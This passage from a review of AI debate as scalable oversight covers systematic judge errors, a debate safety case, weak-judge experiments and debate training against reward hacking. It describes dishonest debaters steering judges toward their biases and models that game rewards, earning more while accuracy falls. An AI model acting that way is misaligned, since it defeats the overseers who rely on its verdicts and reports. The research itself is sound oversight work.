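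This is a good reply, but it depends on the judge being reliable about the small questions. Hilton and Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explain that the theory treats the human judge as an oracle that a checking procedure can consult. The oracle's answers may be somewhat random, so the procedure has to ask often enough to average out the noise. But asking again doesn't help where the judge is systematically wrong. Hilton and Irving acknowledge that systematic human error is a weak point of debate, and look for rule changes that would partly make up for it.

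A judge with only a few systematic errors can still be unsafe, because the debaters influence which small question the judge answers. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge is reliably wrong about five of them. A random check would reach one of those five only 0.5% of the time, but a dishonest debater who knew the judge well might steer every debate towards one of them. Liu and colleagues found that arguments designed to exploit human biases shifted judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

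Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata studied this problem in a 2026 paper on recursive debate. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the paper shows theoretically that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want debate to be safe for the worst claims a debater can reach, not just for average ones. They suggest that diverse juries might help, but predict that larger juries won't if the members share a bias. The results from the panels of Claude judges fit this prediction, since adding judges didn't correct a false belief held by the majority. However, that experiment assigned debaters the statements they had to defend, so it didn't test what happens when debaters choose which claims to argue.

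The theory's defenders have also set out what else it needs. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It rests on four claims:

- The AI system has become good at debate.
- Being good at debate means that the system is mostly honest.
- The system won't become much less honest while in use.
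- The setting can tolerate some errors.

Buhl and colleagues list good human input among the conditions for this argument to work, so a judge that grades conclusions does not refute their theory, but undermines the second claim. A debater that can choose its side wins by choosing the side the judge already agrees with, and many debaters chose that side when an earlier experiment let them. The fourth claim also becomes harder to defend, because a setting that tolerates scattered errors may not tolerate a judge that is wrong about the same subject every time.

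Breaking up a question also creates the problem of combining the small verdicts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that debate has no good way to do this when the evidence is correlated. If a judge relies on the same mistaken belief to reach ten small verdicts, those verdicts may look like ten independent reasons for confidence.

### Judges that check the critic's claims

Some weak judges do learn from an opponent's objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a stronger model propose answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The same model played a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, a form of consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer without a critic.

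The last column gives debate's advantage over consultancy, in points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
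| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52.0% | -0.2 (not significant) |

The two judges on the puzzles gained a lot although they could solve few puzzles themselves. If they had accepted only answers that matched their own, they would have rejected most of the correct ones, so they can't have been grading by agreement in that simple sense. But a judge that fails to solve a puzzle doesn't necessarily believe a wrong solution, so the experiment is weaker evidence about judges with firm opinions.

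In the pairs where debate helped, it made the judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a model for wrong answers reinforces flawed reasoning. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts.

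Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs of critic and judge that gained nothing from debate. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done some checking of its own 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

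A judge that dismisses a critic because it disagrees with the conclusion would presumably also fail the second condition, though for a different reason. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the conditions are hard to separate from general ability. The researchers' summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the result as a capability threshold that the judge has to reach.

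### Training on debate verdicts

The puzzle and programming experiments measured the quality of the verdicts but did not train a model on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve difficult maths problems, using the verdicts of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one condition, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate condition, the model also learned to play a critic, whose reward was one minus the solver's. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

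Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task better. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. Staying near the peak matters more in practice than reaching a higher one, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

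The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, so the model it trained became clearly better than the judge. That would have been difficult if the judge had rewarded only answers it already agreed with. (It isn't conclusive, because each reward was the average of eight verdicts, and eight attempts at a problem can together be more accurate than one.)

These results are good evidence that a critic can make training with a weak judge safer, but they concern judges that accept wrong answers too easily. A judge that grades conclusions also rejects right answers it doesn't believe, and this setup helps less with that. The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, so when the solution is right but the judge doubts it, the critic reinforces the mistake and only the solver argues for the right answer.

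In another experiment, which comes closer to this problem, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. Progress was slow, although the model easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they trained it to do only that. They suspect that the judge was stubborn or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. We would expect a stubborn judge if judges discount counterarguments, but noise would explain the result equally well.

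Telling a model to be honest may not protect it from a biased reward. The researchers instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both kinds nitpicked solutions because the reward favoured it. The reward also led models told to give wrong answers to learn to solve the problems correctly. Rewards from a judge that favoured conclusions it agreed with would probably override instructions to be honest in much the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

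The benefits of debate also depended on how it was set up. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, the critic soon won almost every debate. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training on easier maths problems improved accuracy but made reward hacking worse. They attribute the difference from their own result partly to those problems being too easy for the models. They warn that their result may not carry over to value judgments and other questions without a checkable answer, where judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.
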